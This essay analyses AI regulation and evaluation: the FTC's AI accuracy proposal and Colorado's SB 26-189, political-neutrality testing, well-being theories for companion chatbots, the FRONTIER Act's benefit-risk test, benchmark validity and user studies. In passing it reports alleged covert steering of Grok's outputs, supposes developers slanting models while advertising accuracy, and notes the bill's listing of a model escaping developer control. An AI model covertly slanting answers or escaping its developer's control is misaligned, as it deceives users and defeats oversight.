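Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, gave AI companies broad duties to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact, which is a worse result for one group even if nobody intended to discriminate. xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law compelled discrimination. A federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing it. In May the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

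Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, lending, health care and similar matters. Developers must provide documentation, and businesses that use the tools must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, SB 26-189 divides the fault between the developer and the business using the tool. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or otherwise provided for. The FTC acknowledges that Colorado "materially revised" its law but says the new version raises many of the same concerns.

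Suppose a developer sells a Colorado employer a program that ranks job applicants by how long they are likely to stay. The program marks people down for gaps in their work history, so it ranks many mothers low. Worried about its share of the liability, the developer retrains the program to ignore the gaps, but still promises "the most accurate ranking possible" on its website. On the FTC's theory, the developer has now deceived the employer, and Colorado's law does not excuse the deception.

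### What companies have promised

Public Knowledge and its co-signers object that the FTC cites no survey, consumer research or complaint data to show what users expect, although it requires companies to have evidence for their own claims. They add that the marketing the FTC quotes is evidence against its view of those expectations, because "truth-seeking" and "safe, accurate, and secure" are different promises that customers can choose between.

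The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) looked at what the companies tell users elsewhere. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic warns in its terms that outputs may contain material inaccuracies even when they look right. Google, DeepSeek and xAI give similar warnings. ICLE thinks a court might dismiss "truth-seeking" as puffery, a boast too vague to count as a promise.

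These warnings help the companies less than ICLE suggests. "This answer may contain errors" warns users about failures that the company would fix if it could, but not about answers that it chose to slant. Many of the warnings are also in terms of service, where the FTC would not accept even an explicit disclosure of steering. The agency has a strong case when it can quote a specific promise, like the one on the Colorado developer's website, but a much weaker one when it infers a single promise, to produce the best possible output, from the existence of a whole industry.

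### No unaltered model to return to

The joint comment's main technical argument concerns the second premise. No earlier version of the model was accurate, though the claim that a company "suppressed" accuracy seems to assume that one was. In the strictest technical sense, the "accuracy" of a newly pretrained model is how closely it matches patterns in text, and nobody can complete post-training without choosing which answers to reward.

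Having a representative group of people rate the answers would not remove the problem. The comment quotes *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock (2026), which argues that the outputs would still tend to reproduce the norms and biases of the raters' society at that time.

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a test in which the law firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. ChatGPT chose Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King, while Claude and Gemini both replaced Einstein with Henry Ford. Nobody can look up which list is best. ZwillGen also asks how the FTC would treat a developer that trains a model not to flatter its users. Such training makes answers more accurate but overrides the apparent wishes of the many users who like flattery.

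This argument seriously weakens Executive Order 14365, whose phrase "alterations to the truthful outputs" assumes that there were original truthful outputs to alter. It weakens the FTC's theory less, because deception is a mismatch between a product and what its seller says about it, which can be found without an unaltered model for comparison. If a developer trained a model to give a false date for a battle while advertising its accuracy, a history book and the training instructions would be enough to prove deception.

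ZwillGen points out that the FTC's theory also covers a company that deliberately makes its system give "a worse output" to serve another goal. A wrong date is clearly worse than a right one, but whether the Colorado program's ranking is worse depends on what the ranking is for. Ignoring gaps in work history might make the program worse at predicting how long people stay but better at finding people who can do the job.

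Critics also reject the FTC's assumption that reducing bias makes AI systems less accurate. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from a group of consumer lawyers, makes this objection, as does ZwillGen, which gives the example of facial recognition. Developers trained early systems mostly on white, male faces, and the systems worked well for white men but worse for women and people with darker skin. Better training data made them more accurate overall. The example shows that reducing bias can improve accuracy, but not that it always will. The FTC would have to show a loss of accuracy in each case, and its proposal gives no method for doing so.

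### Who decides what is accurate

In earlier AI cases, the FTC challenged companies' claims about their products. It acted against Workado over the stated accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text, and against DoNotPay for saying its chatbot could replace a lawyer. The remedy in such cases is to stop making the claim. Public Knowledge and its co-signers argue that the new proposal reverses this, because a company that has advertised accuracy must either build its model to the FTC's idea of accuracy or publish a disclaimer that satisfies the FTC.

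They consider this unconstitutional. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose and arrange other people's posts. The joint comment and ICLE extend this reasoning to developers who choose what a model learns and how it answers. Speech also does not lose protection merely because it is false, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The joint comment gives the hypothetical example of an agency telling newspapers that they have implicitly promised the truth, and must therefore change their editorial practices or print a prominent disclaimer. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees a precedent in the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its selection of stories could deceive users.

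Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) anticipates the FTC's reply that it would pursue only misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This reply is convincing when the FTC sues over an explicit statement on a website. It is less convincing when the promise is implied and the only evidence of steering is the AI's answers, because the FTC would then have to decide which answers are distorted.

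Officials might judge poorly. The World Health Organization's vaccine-safety committee reviewed 31 primary studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now describes that conclusion as "not an evidence-based claim". If the FTC followed the CDC, it could act against the health chatbot for giving parents the correct answer. Spencer Fane's lawyers warn that a later administration could use the same power against other targets. The joint comment describes a hypothetical case in which a future commission rules on what models say about climate science.

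The opponents themselves accuse xAI of hidden steering. They cite one update after which Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and another after which it praised Elon Musk effusively. They complain that the FTC never investigated. These incidents are probably the best evidence that the agency has identified a real problem, but its inaction is a reason to doubt that it would enforce the policy evenly.

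The disclosure option raises its own constitutional question. Courts generally let the government compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The joint comment argues that a statement such as "we put our ideology ahead of accuracy" is closer to a confession of belief. It suggests requiring companies to publish their system prompts instead, because the text already exists and nobody has to characterize it. Publishing the prompts would expose the instruction to praise the cough syrup, but not a preference that the developer had trained into the model's weights.

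### Whether Colorado's law has to give way

The claim about state law is the weakest of the four. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the FTC relies on implied preemption, which usually requires a conflict. Either nobody could obey both laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. ICLE, which shares the FTC's wish for a single national policy, illustrates the first kind with a case in which state law required makers of generic drugs to strengthen their warning labels, while federal law forbade them to change the labels on their own. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes it impossible for a company to obey both that law and Section 5.

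Colorado's law does not seem to conflict with Section 5. The developer of the ranking program could retrain it and tell customers prominently that the ranking ignores gaps in work history. It would then comply with Colorado's law and, by the FTC's account of disclosure, with Section 5. A conflict would arise only if Colorado required the developer to hide the change, but the law requires documentation and notices. The FTC could still argue that such laws obstruct its work by pushing developers toward changes that are hard to explain fully. Arnold & Porter mentions this argument, and no court has ruled on it.

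EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) says that the FTC cannot settle the matter in a policy statement, and accuses the agency of bypassing Congress, where attempts to block state AI laws had failed. The joint comment cites the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted a policy statement on internet freedom in 2005 and later tried to enforce it against Comcast. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Executive Order 14365 also calls for draft legislation to override state AI laws, which would hardly be necessary if the FTC could override those laws alone.

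### How testers measure even-handedness

A regulator that wanted to enforce neutrality would need a way to measure it. The usual method is to write pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides. A tester might ask the health chatbot for one essay arguing that the state should require childhood vaccines and another arguing that parents should decide. A grader, often another language model, compares the two responses for quality, length, caveats and willingness to help.

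Anthropic published a test of political neutrality in November 2025, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A Claude model graded the answers on whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views, and whether the system refused to answer. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a test of about 500 questions, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily slanted. Its grader checked for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side.

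A single score can leave out a lot. Suppose a tester gives three chatbots the same 200 pairs and counts a pair as even when the two answers are about equally good.

| Chatbot | Even pairs | Better answer for the left | Better answer for the right | Share even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 10 | 10 | 90% |
| B | 180 | 20 | 0 | 90% |
| C, which declines every request | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A and B get the same score, but only B consistently favors one side. If each uneven pair were equally likely to go either way, a 20–0 split in one direction or the other would happen in about one test in 500,000, so B's lean is almost certainly not due to chance. A split of 13–7 or wider would happen in about one test in four. C gets the best score but is useless, which is why both companies also count refusals.

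The result depends on the grader and on the choice of pairs. A grader that shares the chatbot's lean may miss it, though a tester can have a different company's model regrade the same answers. The choice of pairs is harder to correct. Compulsory vaccination makes a fair pair, but whether vaccines cause autism does not, because that question is settled. Before the test begins, someone has to decide which questions are open, and a test that includes many settled ones will penalize accurate answers.

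Rozado and Tetlock distinguish viewpoint preferences from epistemic integrity. A chatbot might favor compulsory vaccination and still report the evidence on side effects correctly, including evidence that weakens its case. Another might write equally favorable essays for both sides and fill them with invented studies. Paired prompts would catch the first chatbot but could easily pass the second, which is far more dangerous for a parent deciding about a vaccine. A tester has to detect the second kind by checking its claims against sources, or by swapping the political direction of a piece of evidence and seeing whether the chatbot judges its quality by the same standard.

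### What the scores can support in law

An even-handedness score is most useful in a contract. A federal agency buying a chatbot can require a minimum score on a specific test, just as it can specify the battery life of a laptop, and a vendor that dislikes the test can sell to other customers.

In consumer law, the score matters if it bears on a claim the company has made. Companies must have evidence for what they advertise, and both ZwillGen and the joint comment would prefer that the FTC rely on this rule. If the health company advertised its chatbot as "politically even-handed", the FTC could ask for the test results, and a 20–0 split would be strong evidence against the claim. If the company had promised nothing about politics, the same split would still show a lean, but it wouldn't contradict anything the company had claimed.

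A score also cannot show why a chatbot leans. The FTC's theory concerns deliberate steering, but B's lean could have come from its training text, its raters or an instruction by the chief executive. Only internal records, such as training instructions, system prompts and staff messages, could show which of these was the cause. Whatever the cause, a bad score would not entitle the government to order a correction. In *Moody* the Supreme Court held that it is not for government to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

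A law might only require companies to publish their scores, which the joint comment describes as a possibility for later. It cites a review of language-model benchmarks in which nearly every paper had weaknesses in at least one area, often because the quality it measured was undefined or disputed. As long as benchmarks have these weaknesses, a company could argue that its score is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the government cannot make it publish one.

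## What counts as a benefit to users

In its draft certificate, the health company also promised that its chatbot "helps people". Before anyone can test this promise, the company has to say what counts as help, compared with what, for whom and over what period. Changing any of these answers can change whether the same chatbot passes.

### In what sense

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful for getting something else. They usually sort theories of well-being into three kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's work in 1984. Hedonists think that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists think that it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people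 for reasons other than the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

The theories differ most clearly over companion chatbots, which companies design for friendship, romance or emotional support. Suppose a retired man talks to one for two hours every evening. He enjoys the conversations and wants to continue them, and he has stopped going to his choir.

A hedonist would judge the man's evenings with the chatbot by how they feel. On this view, he is better off if they are more pleasant than choir practice and leave him less lonely, even though he isn't talking to a person. Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is the best-known objection. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know they were unreal. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake because people want to do things, not just feel as if they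 had done them. Someone who agrees with him may think the same about the man's friendship with the chatbot. Hedonists can reply that people who value real activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from life, which would explain the intuition against plugging in without refuting hedonism.

A desire theorist would ask whether the man is getting what he wants. Economists came to favor this approach because choices reveal desires, and the chatbot's maker could point out that he returns every evening. But Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure, creates a strong craving every morning and causes suffering if the person goes without. The drug is free and never runs out, so anyone who takes it satisfies a strong desire every day, yet few people would say it improves their lives.

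*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a much milder split between wanting and liking. In a randomised trial, about 2,000 British adults talked to a model every weekday for four weeks, and the researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user. Users at first rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points. The warmer versions nevertheless left users sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

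Desire theorists can answer such cases by giving priority to what a person wants for their life as a whole, or by counting only what the person would want if fully informed. On either version, the fact that the man comes back every day is poor evidence that he benefits. A tester would have to tell him how such habits turned out for other people and then ask whether he wants to spend his evenings this way.

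An objective list theorist would probably say that he is worse off. The choir gave him friends, and on most lists a chatbot cannot replace them, even if he enjoys the chatbot more and would choose it again with full information. Critics usually object that this view is elitist. Some philosophers respond that the goods on the list count only when the person also enjoys or wants them. Others put autonomy on the list, so that making his own choice is itself good for him.

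A company cannot avoid this dispute by using a standard questionnaire. A daily mood survey fits hedonism, retention figures fit a simple desire theory, and a questionnaire about relationships, purpose and achievement is close to an objective list. The theories tend to agree about extreme cases. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, simulates users who have withdrawn from human contact and depend almost entirely on the chatbot. The paper argues that a chatbot that encourages this is failing its user, whether or not companion chatbots do good on average. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that avoiding harm is easier to measure, and to justify across different values, than promoting a good life. This is one reason safety tests are much further developed than tests of benefit.

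### Compared with what

How good a chatbot looks depends on the comparator, the alternative users would otherwise have had. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a randomised study of 296 new university students, who spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal. The chatbot is therefore a poor choice if a lonely student would otherwise have texted someone, but merely harmless if not. A company that can choose its own comparator will prefer the journal to texting a person, because the journal makes its chatbot look better.

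When the first chatbots appeared, it would have been natural to compare the health chatbot with a search engine. For many users, the alternative is now an existing chatbot. Laukkonen and colleagues cite figures of more than a billion people a month using standalone AI systems and more than two billion seeing Google's AI search summaries. In a survey before their trial, Kirk and colleagues found that a third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. A certificate that compared the health chatbot with an ordinary search engine could therefore become misleading even if the chatbot stayed the same.

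Updating the comparator also causes problems. Suppose two companies sell identical health chatbots, and both are far more useful to parents than an ordinary search. Neither improves on the other, so a strict certifier would refuse both, although families would lose a great deal if both disappeared. A harmful chatbot could also pass if most people already use one that harms them slightly more. A fixed comparator, such as a telephone nurse, avoids both problems, but over time fewer parents would have called the nurse if the chatbot didn't exist. A certifier would do best to require one comparison with a fixed alternative and another with the leading free product, and to publish both.

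### To whom

A product can also affect people who never use it. If most parents in a town ask the chatbot about fevers, the clinic might close its telephone line, and a grandmother without a smartphone could no longer call the nurse. If the clinic kept the line open, she would get through faster. A survey of the chatbot's users would miss both effects.

Effects on non-users can be large enough to turn a benefit into a harm. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that measured what TikTok and Instagram were worth to more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram, so both products looked valuable. The researchers then asked about deactivating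 the accounts of all participating students at the same university, including the student's own. In that case, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for the deactivation. On average, users would have paid $24 for the TikTok deactivation and $6 for the Instagram one.

The two results are consistent because they use different comparators. Let u(1, X) be a user's well-being, in dollars, when a fraction X of other people use the product, and u(0, X) that of a non-user. Set well-being at zero for a world in which nobody uses it. The usual measure of benefit is

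u(1, X) − u(0, X),

which compares using the product with being left out. The benefit of the product's existence is just u(1, X). For TikTok the averages were 55 and −24, which implies that u(0, X) is −79. A student who quit alone would be $79 worse off than in a world without TikTok, while one who stayed would be $24 worse off. Staying is the better choice for each student, but the $55 it is worth is only an escape from a loss that TikTok itself creates.

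Users most often gave fear of missing out as their reason for staying. Map apps, which the researchers tested in the same way, kept a large positive value, so the method does not make every product look harmful. The dollar figures are less certain, because only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and participants thought there was about a 45% chance that the mass Instagram deactivation would go ahead.

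A health chatbot's value depends much less than TikTok's on what a user's friends are using, so a reversal of this size seems unlikely. The risk is greater for AI that helps people compete. An applicant may need a chatbot to write job applications because every other applicant has one, even if all of them might prefer that nobody had one. A certificate based on users' satisfaction would count the chatbot as a benefit.

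### Over what period

A chatbot's answer about a child's fever might calm a parent at midnight but prove wrong by morning. Over a year, the parent might learn from the chatbot which fevers matter, or might stop learning because it is always there to ask. Kirk and colleagues found that the appeal of their warmer models faded. They conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like such a system later.

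Evidence over longer periods tends to be harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a popular companion service, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. But heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, and the indirect link, through continued use, was tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations of well-being for each standard deviation of initial intensity. The second survey measured chatbot use and well-being at the same time, so it can't rule out that loneliness led people to the chatbot. *CoMPASS* cites other research in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

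A certificate has to state the period it covers, because "reduces loneliness over two weeks" is a different claim from "reduces loneliness". The two-week claim is easier to prove but of little use to someone who plans to use the product for years.

### When some users gain and others lose

Suppose the health company has settled all four questions. It measures health and peace of mind over one year, in units of well-being, and knows the effect on each of 10,000 users compared with using nothing. In this invented example, 9,000 users gain 1 unit each, perhaps by avoiding a night of worry. Another 900 gain nothing. The other 100 lose 50 units each because the chatbot reassured them and they saw a doctor too late. The total is 9,000 − 5,000 = 4,000 units, an average of +0.4 per user. A free alternative would have averaged +0.6.

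| What the certifier looks at | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, compared with nothing | +0.4 | Pass |
| Average effect, compared with the free alternative | −0.2 | Fail |
| Share of users who gain, compared with nothing | 90% | Pass, if a majority is enough |
| Share of users badly hurt | 1% | Fail, if the limit is 1 in 1,000 |

The company could truthfully advertise that nine in ten users benefit, but not that people are better off on average choosing its chatbot over the free one.

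The averages also depend on assuming that each badly hurt user loses 50 units. Someone has to choose that figure by deciding how many nights of worry are as bad as one late diagnosis. The chatbot is better on average than using nothing if the loss is below 90 units, and better than the free alternative if it is below 30. Any figure between 30 and 90 therefore produces the same split between the first two rows.

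Those who favor averages can argue that an average counts everyone's well-being equally. A parent who opens the chatbot doesn't know which group the family will fall into, and the average is the best single guide to what to expect. Refusing a system with a higher average also harms people, such as those the alternative serves worse, though they are harder to identify. This is close to the utilitarian view that the right action produces the most well-being overall. Critics object that this view lets the nights of worry saved for 5,000 families cancel out serious harm to 100 others. Egalitarians would give priority to people who are worse off. If the certifier counted losses double, the total would be −1,000 and the chatbot would fail even compared with having no chatbot.

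A limit on harm gives each user some assurance, regardless of how other users fare. The certifier might refuse any system that seriously hurts more than one user in 1,000, or that leaves any identifiable group worse off. The company would then have a strong reason to find out who the 100 harmed users are. If they are mostly families with babies under three months old, the chatbot could send all such parents straight to a doctor. If this eliminated the 100 losses and changed nothing else, the average would rise to +0.9, well above the free alternative. Choosing the groups is difficult because, with enough of them, one will do badly by chance. A very strict limit would also keep out products that prevent far more harm than they cause.

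The third option is to publish the whole distribution and let users decide. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have consented to from goals that experts impose on them, and want people to be able to choose what a system pursues on their behalf. This appeals to people who think well-being depends on one's own desires, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can also be sure of what is good for people and still oppose forcing it on them. In the fever case, however, the parent chooses for the child, who bears the harm. Informed choice also wouldn't get the students off TikTok, since each had good reason to stay. Somebody would still have to measure the effects before users could know about them.

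A certificate for a product that can delay a sick child's treatment should probably require both a limit on serious harm and better average results than the free alternative. Leaving the choice to users makes more sense for a tool that helps adults write letters, where a bad result is usually mild and affects the person who chose the tool.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition

Under the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on catastrophic risk, a developer's risk mitigation would be acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both (U.S. House of Representatives). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophe as a single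 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves particular conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values. If B is the expected benefit, L the loss in a catastrophe and p its probability after mitigation, the mitigation is acceptable when B > p × L, or p < B/L. In a hypothetical case with benefits of $100 billion and a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the break-even probability is 1%. If experts' estimates of p in that case run from 0.01% to 5%, the expected loss is between $1 billion and $500 billion, so the model may be clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable.

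Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, which fails, but the geometric mean, which people often use when estimates differ by factors of ten or more, is about 0.22%, which passes. The definition includes no rule for choosing between them, or for deciding how cautious to be when the range includes the break-even point.

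The definition requires only that benefits be anticipated, so a forecast might be enough. It doesn't specify a unit, a period, whose benefits count, or what to compare them with. If rival models would provide 95% of the same benefits anyway, the new model adds only $5 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.05%. The bill does make this kind of comparison for risks, by excluding dangers from information that the public can already get in similar form from sources other than AI models. An assessor who counted all of a model's benefits but only its additional risks would tilt the balance toward approval.

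Ordinary harm to users does not count as a catastrophe under the bill. The injuries to the 100 families whom the health chatbot hurt would not qualify, because they came from separate conversations rather than a single incident of a listed kind. An assessor might subtract those injuries from the anticipated benefits, but the definition does not require it. Larger benefits also justify larger risks. Under the same calculation, $1 trillion in benefits would justify a 10% chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe, even if the people who suffered it were not the ones who had benefited.

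Assessors would have to fill some of these gaps themselves by proposing metrics and methods when they apply for a license. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills cleared by House committees over the summer had reached a full House vote.

### Choosing the goals in public

Some proposals would have a public body choose the benefits that AI should provide. In The Regulatory Review's *It's Time for Humanity's Best Exam for AI*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, calls for a benchmark named "Humanity's Best Exam". The name responds to Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard test questions. Frazier's sample tasks include detecting early diabetic retinopathy with more than 95% accuracy, designing three new antibiotics within a year, predicting local flash floods six hours ahead, and writing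 six-month learning plans that raise students' results by an average of two grade levels.

Frazier expects developers to compete on such a benchmark as they do on others, which seems a good reason to create it. But most of the tasks end before anyone has benefited. Detecting retinopathy saves a patient's sight only if treatment follows, and a flood warning helps only if people receive it and can leave. The learning plans come closest to measuring an effect on people. The exam would also mainly test capability, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model does more good than harm.

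Frazier accepts that "societal benefit" can be subjective. To address this, Frazier proposes an independent consortium of academics, charities, international organizations, subject experts, ethicists and civil society groups. The consortium would publish its method for choosing goals, perhaps starting from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and expert panels would keep the tasks up to date.

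An open procedure makes the choice easier to challenge, but the choice is still political. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the same problem for objective list theories, which have to explain what belongs on the list, who should decide, and whether people who want something else may be overridden. Two consortia that agreed on the list would still rank the same models differently if one valued a better carbon-capture catalyst above better schooling and the other did the reverse. Frazier's own aims include a more hopeful public debate about AI and a move away from "fear-driven legislation", which many supporters of stricter laws would oppose.

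Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centers of oversight instead of a single list, and systems that communities can adapt to their own idea of a good life. Several of them work at Google DeepMind, and others at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are partly proposing goals for their own employers' products. Many certifiers would respect disagreement better than one would, but companies could take their products to whichever certifier had the weakest requirements.

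A list of benefits can be political and still be legitimate. Legislatures make such choices all the time, as Germany's did when it defined benefit for health apps. The choice is easier for some products than for others. Almost any list would include a child's recovery from meningitis, so a certificate for a fever chatbot could rest on wide agreement. But a general chatbot also advises people on whether to leave a marriage, change religion or have another child, and a consortium would have to take sides to say which answers to those questions count as a benefit.

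## From test scores to measured effects on people

A certifier that knows which benefit to look for still has to measure it. The health company's draft certificate relies on a score on medical questions and on ratings from trial users. Both are easy to collect, but neither measures anyone's health. Several recent studies have recorded both a convenient measure of this kind and one closer to the outcome people care about. The two often disagreed, and in a few cases they supported opposite conclusions.

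### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity, the match between a test and the quality it is meant to measure, is a matter of degree. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems. It is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, and a model's score is the share of its answers that exactly match the key. A model with a high score can very probably do grade-school math, but the score is weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general. A model can lose points by misreading a problem or making an arithmetic mistake, and it can gain points if its training data contained the problems. Models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals.

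Psychologists worked out the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Tests of the same quality should agree with one another (convergent validity) and should agree less with tests of other qualities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both checks to language models, starting from what statisticians call a latent factor model. In its simplest form, the score on test i is

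xᵢ = λᵢθ + εᵢ,

where θ is the hidden ability, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score. If scores and ability are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is λ₁ × λ₂. Two medical exams that each have a λ of 0.9 would therefore have a correlation of 0.81.

The health company might cite such a correlation as proof that its exams measure medical knowledge. But if history exam scores correlated just as strongly with the medical exam scores, the shared ability would more likely be skill at taking exams. Even if the medical exams passed both checks, they might measure medical knowledge very well without measuring whether the chatbot can get a tired parent to describe the important symptoms.

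Most benchmarks have had much less scrutiny than this. Bean and colleagues searched papers that six leading conferences published between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts examined the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About a fifth of the papers didn't define the quality they measured, and nearly half of the definitions in the others were contested. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took its questions only from data that was easy to get, which can distort scores in ways that are hard to notice. For example, an exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it doesn't predict how a model handles harder ones. Only 16% of the papers estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test, and only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

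This is the review that the digital-rights groups cited to the FTC. Its percentages are approximate because when two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including many in their product announcements.

Stanford HAI suggests that officials ask what a company claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim. Its main example is GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, which companies have cited as evidence that a model can "reason". GPQA may be a good test of answering multiple-choice science questions, but the claim about reasoning goes further than that, and a better benchmark would not correct it.

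### A medical chatbot with and without its user

One randomised experiment comes close to testing the invented health chatbot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in Britain what they would do in medical situations that might arise at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a person in each scenario should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots or to a control group, who could use any source they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew.

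The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user then lists a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. On the course of action, the models alone were right 56% of the time on average, while people with a chatbot were right less than 45% of the time, about as often as people without one. A certificate stating that the chatbot "identifies relevant conditions in 95% of cases" would have been accurate for the model alone but would have greatly overstated how often its users identified them.

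Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something the model needed. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Only 39% of the conditions on users' final lists were correct, so users were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

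The study's most useful finding for a certifier is that models' scores on a cheaper test were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. For that test, the researchers picked 236 questions on the same medical conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

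Many developers now test chatbots on simulated users, which are language models told to play a person. Bean and colleagues also tried this. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time and named a relevant condition 61% of the time, both better than the real participants. They also failed on different scenarios. If simulations predicted human results perfectly, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients would be 10 points easier for people, a slope of 1. The slopes for the three models were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action and indistinguishable from zero for naming conditions.

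*Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, but the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would do any better. A model that questioned users the way a doctor does could probably close much of the gap. Some current models may already do this, but exam scores don't measure it. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role, whereas a parent with a sick child might describe the symptoms more carefully or be too frightened to do so.

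### Programmers' time and the software they release

A trial by METR, a nonprofit research organization, casts doubt on whether programmers can judge how much AI helps them, even though they use it for hours a day and can see whether the code works. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers who used AI mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

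Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

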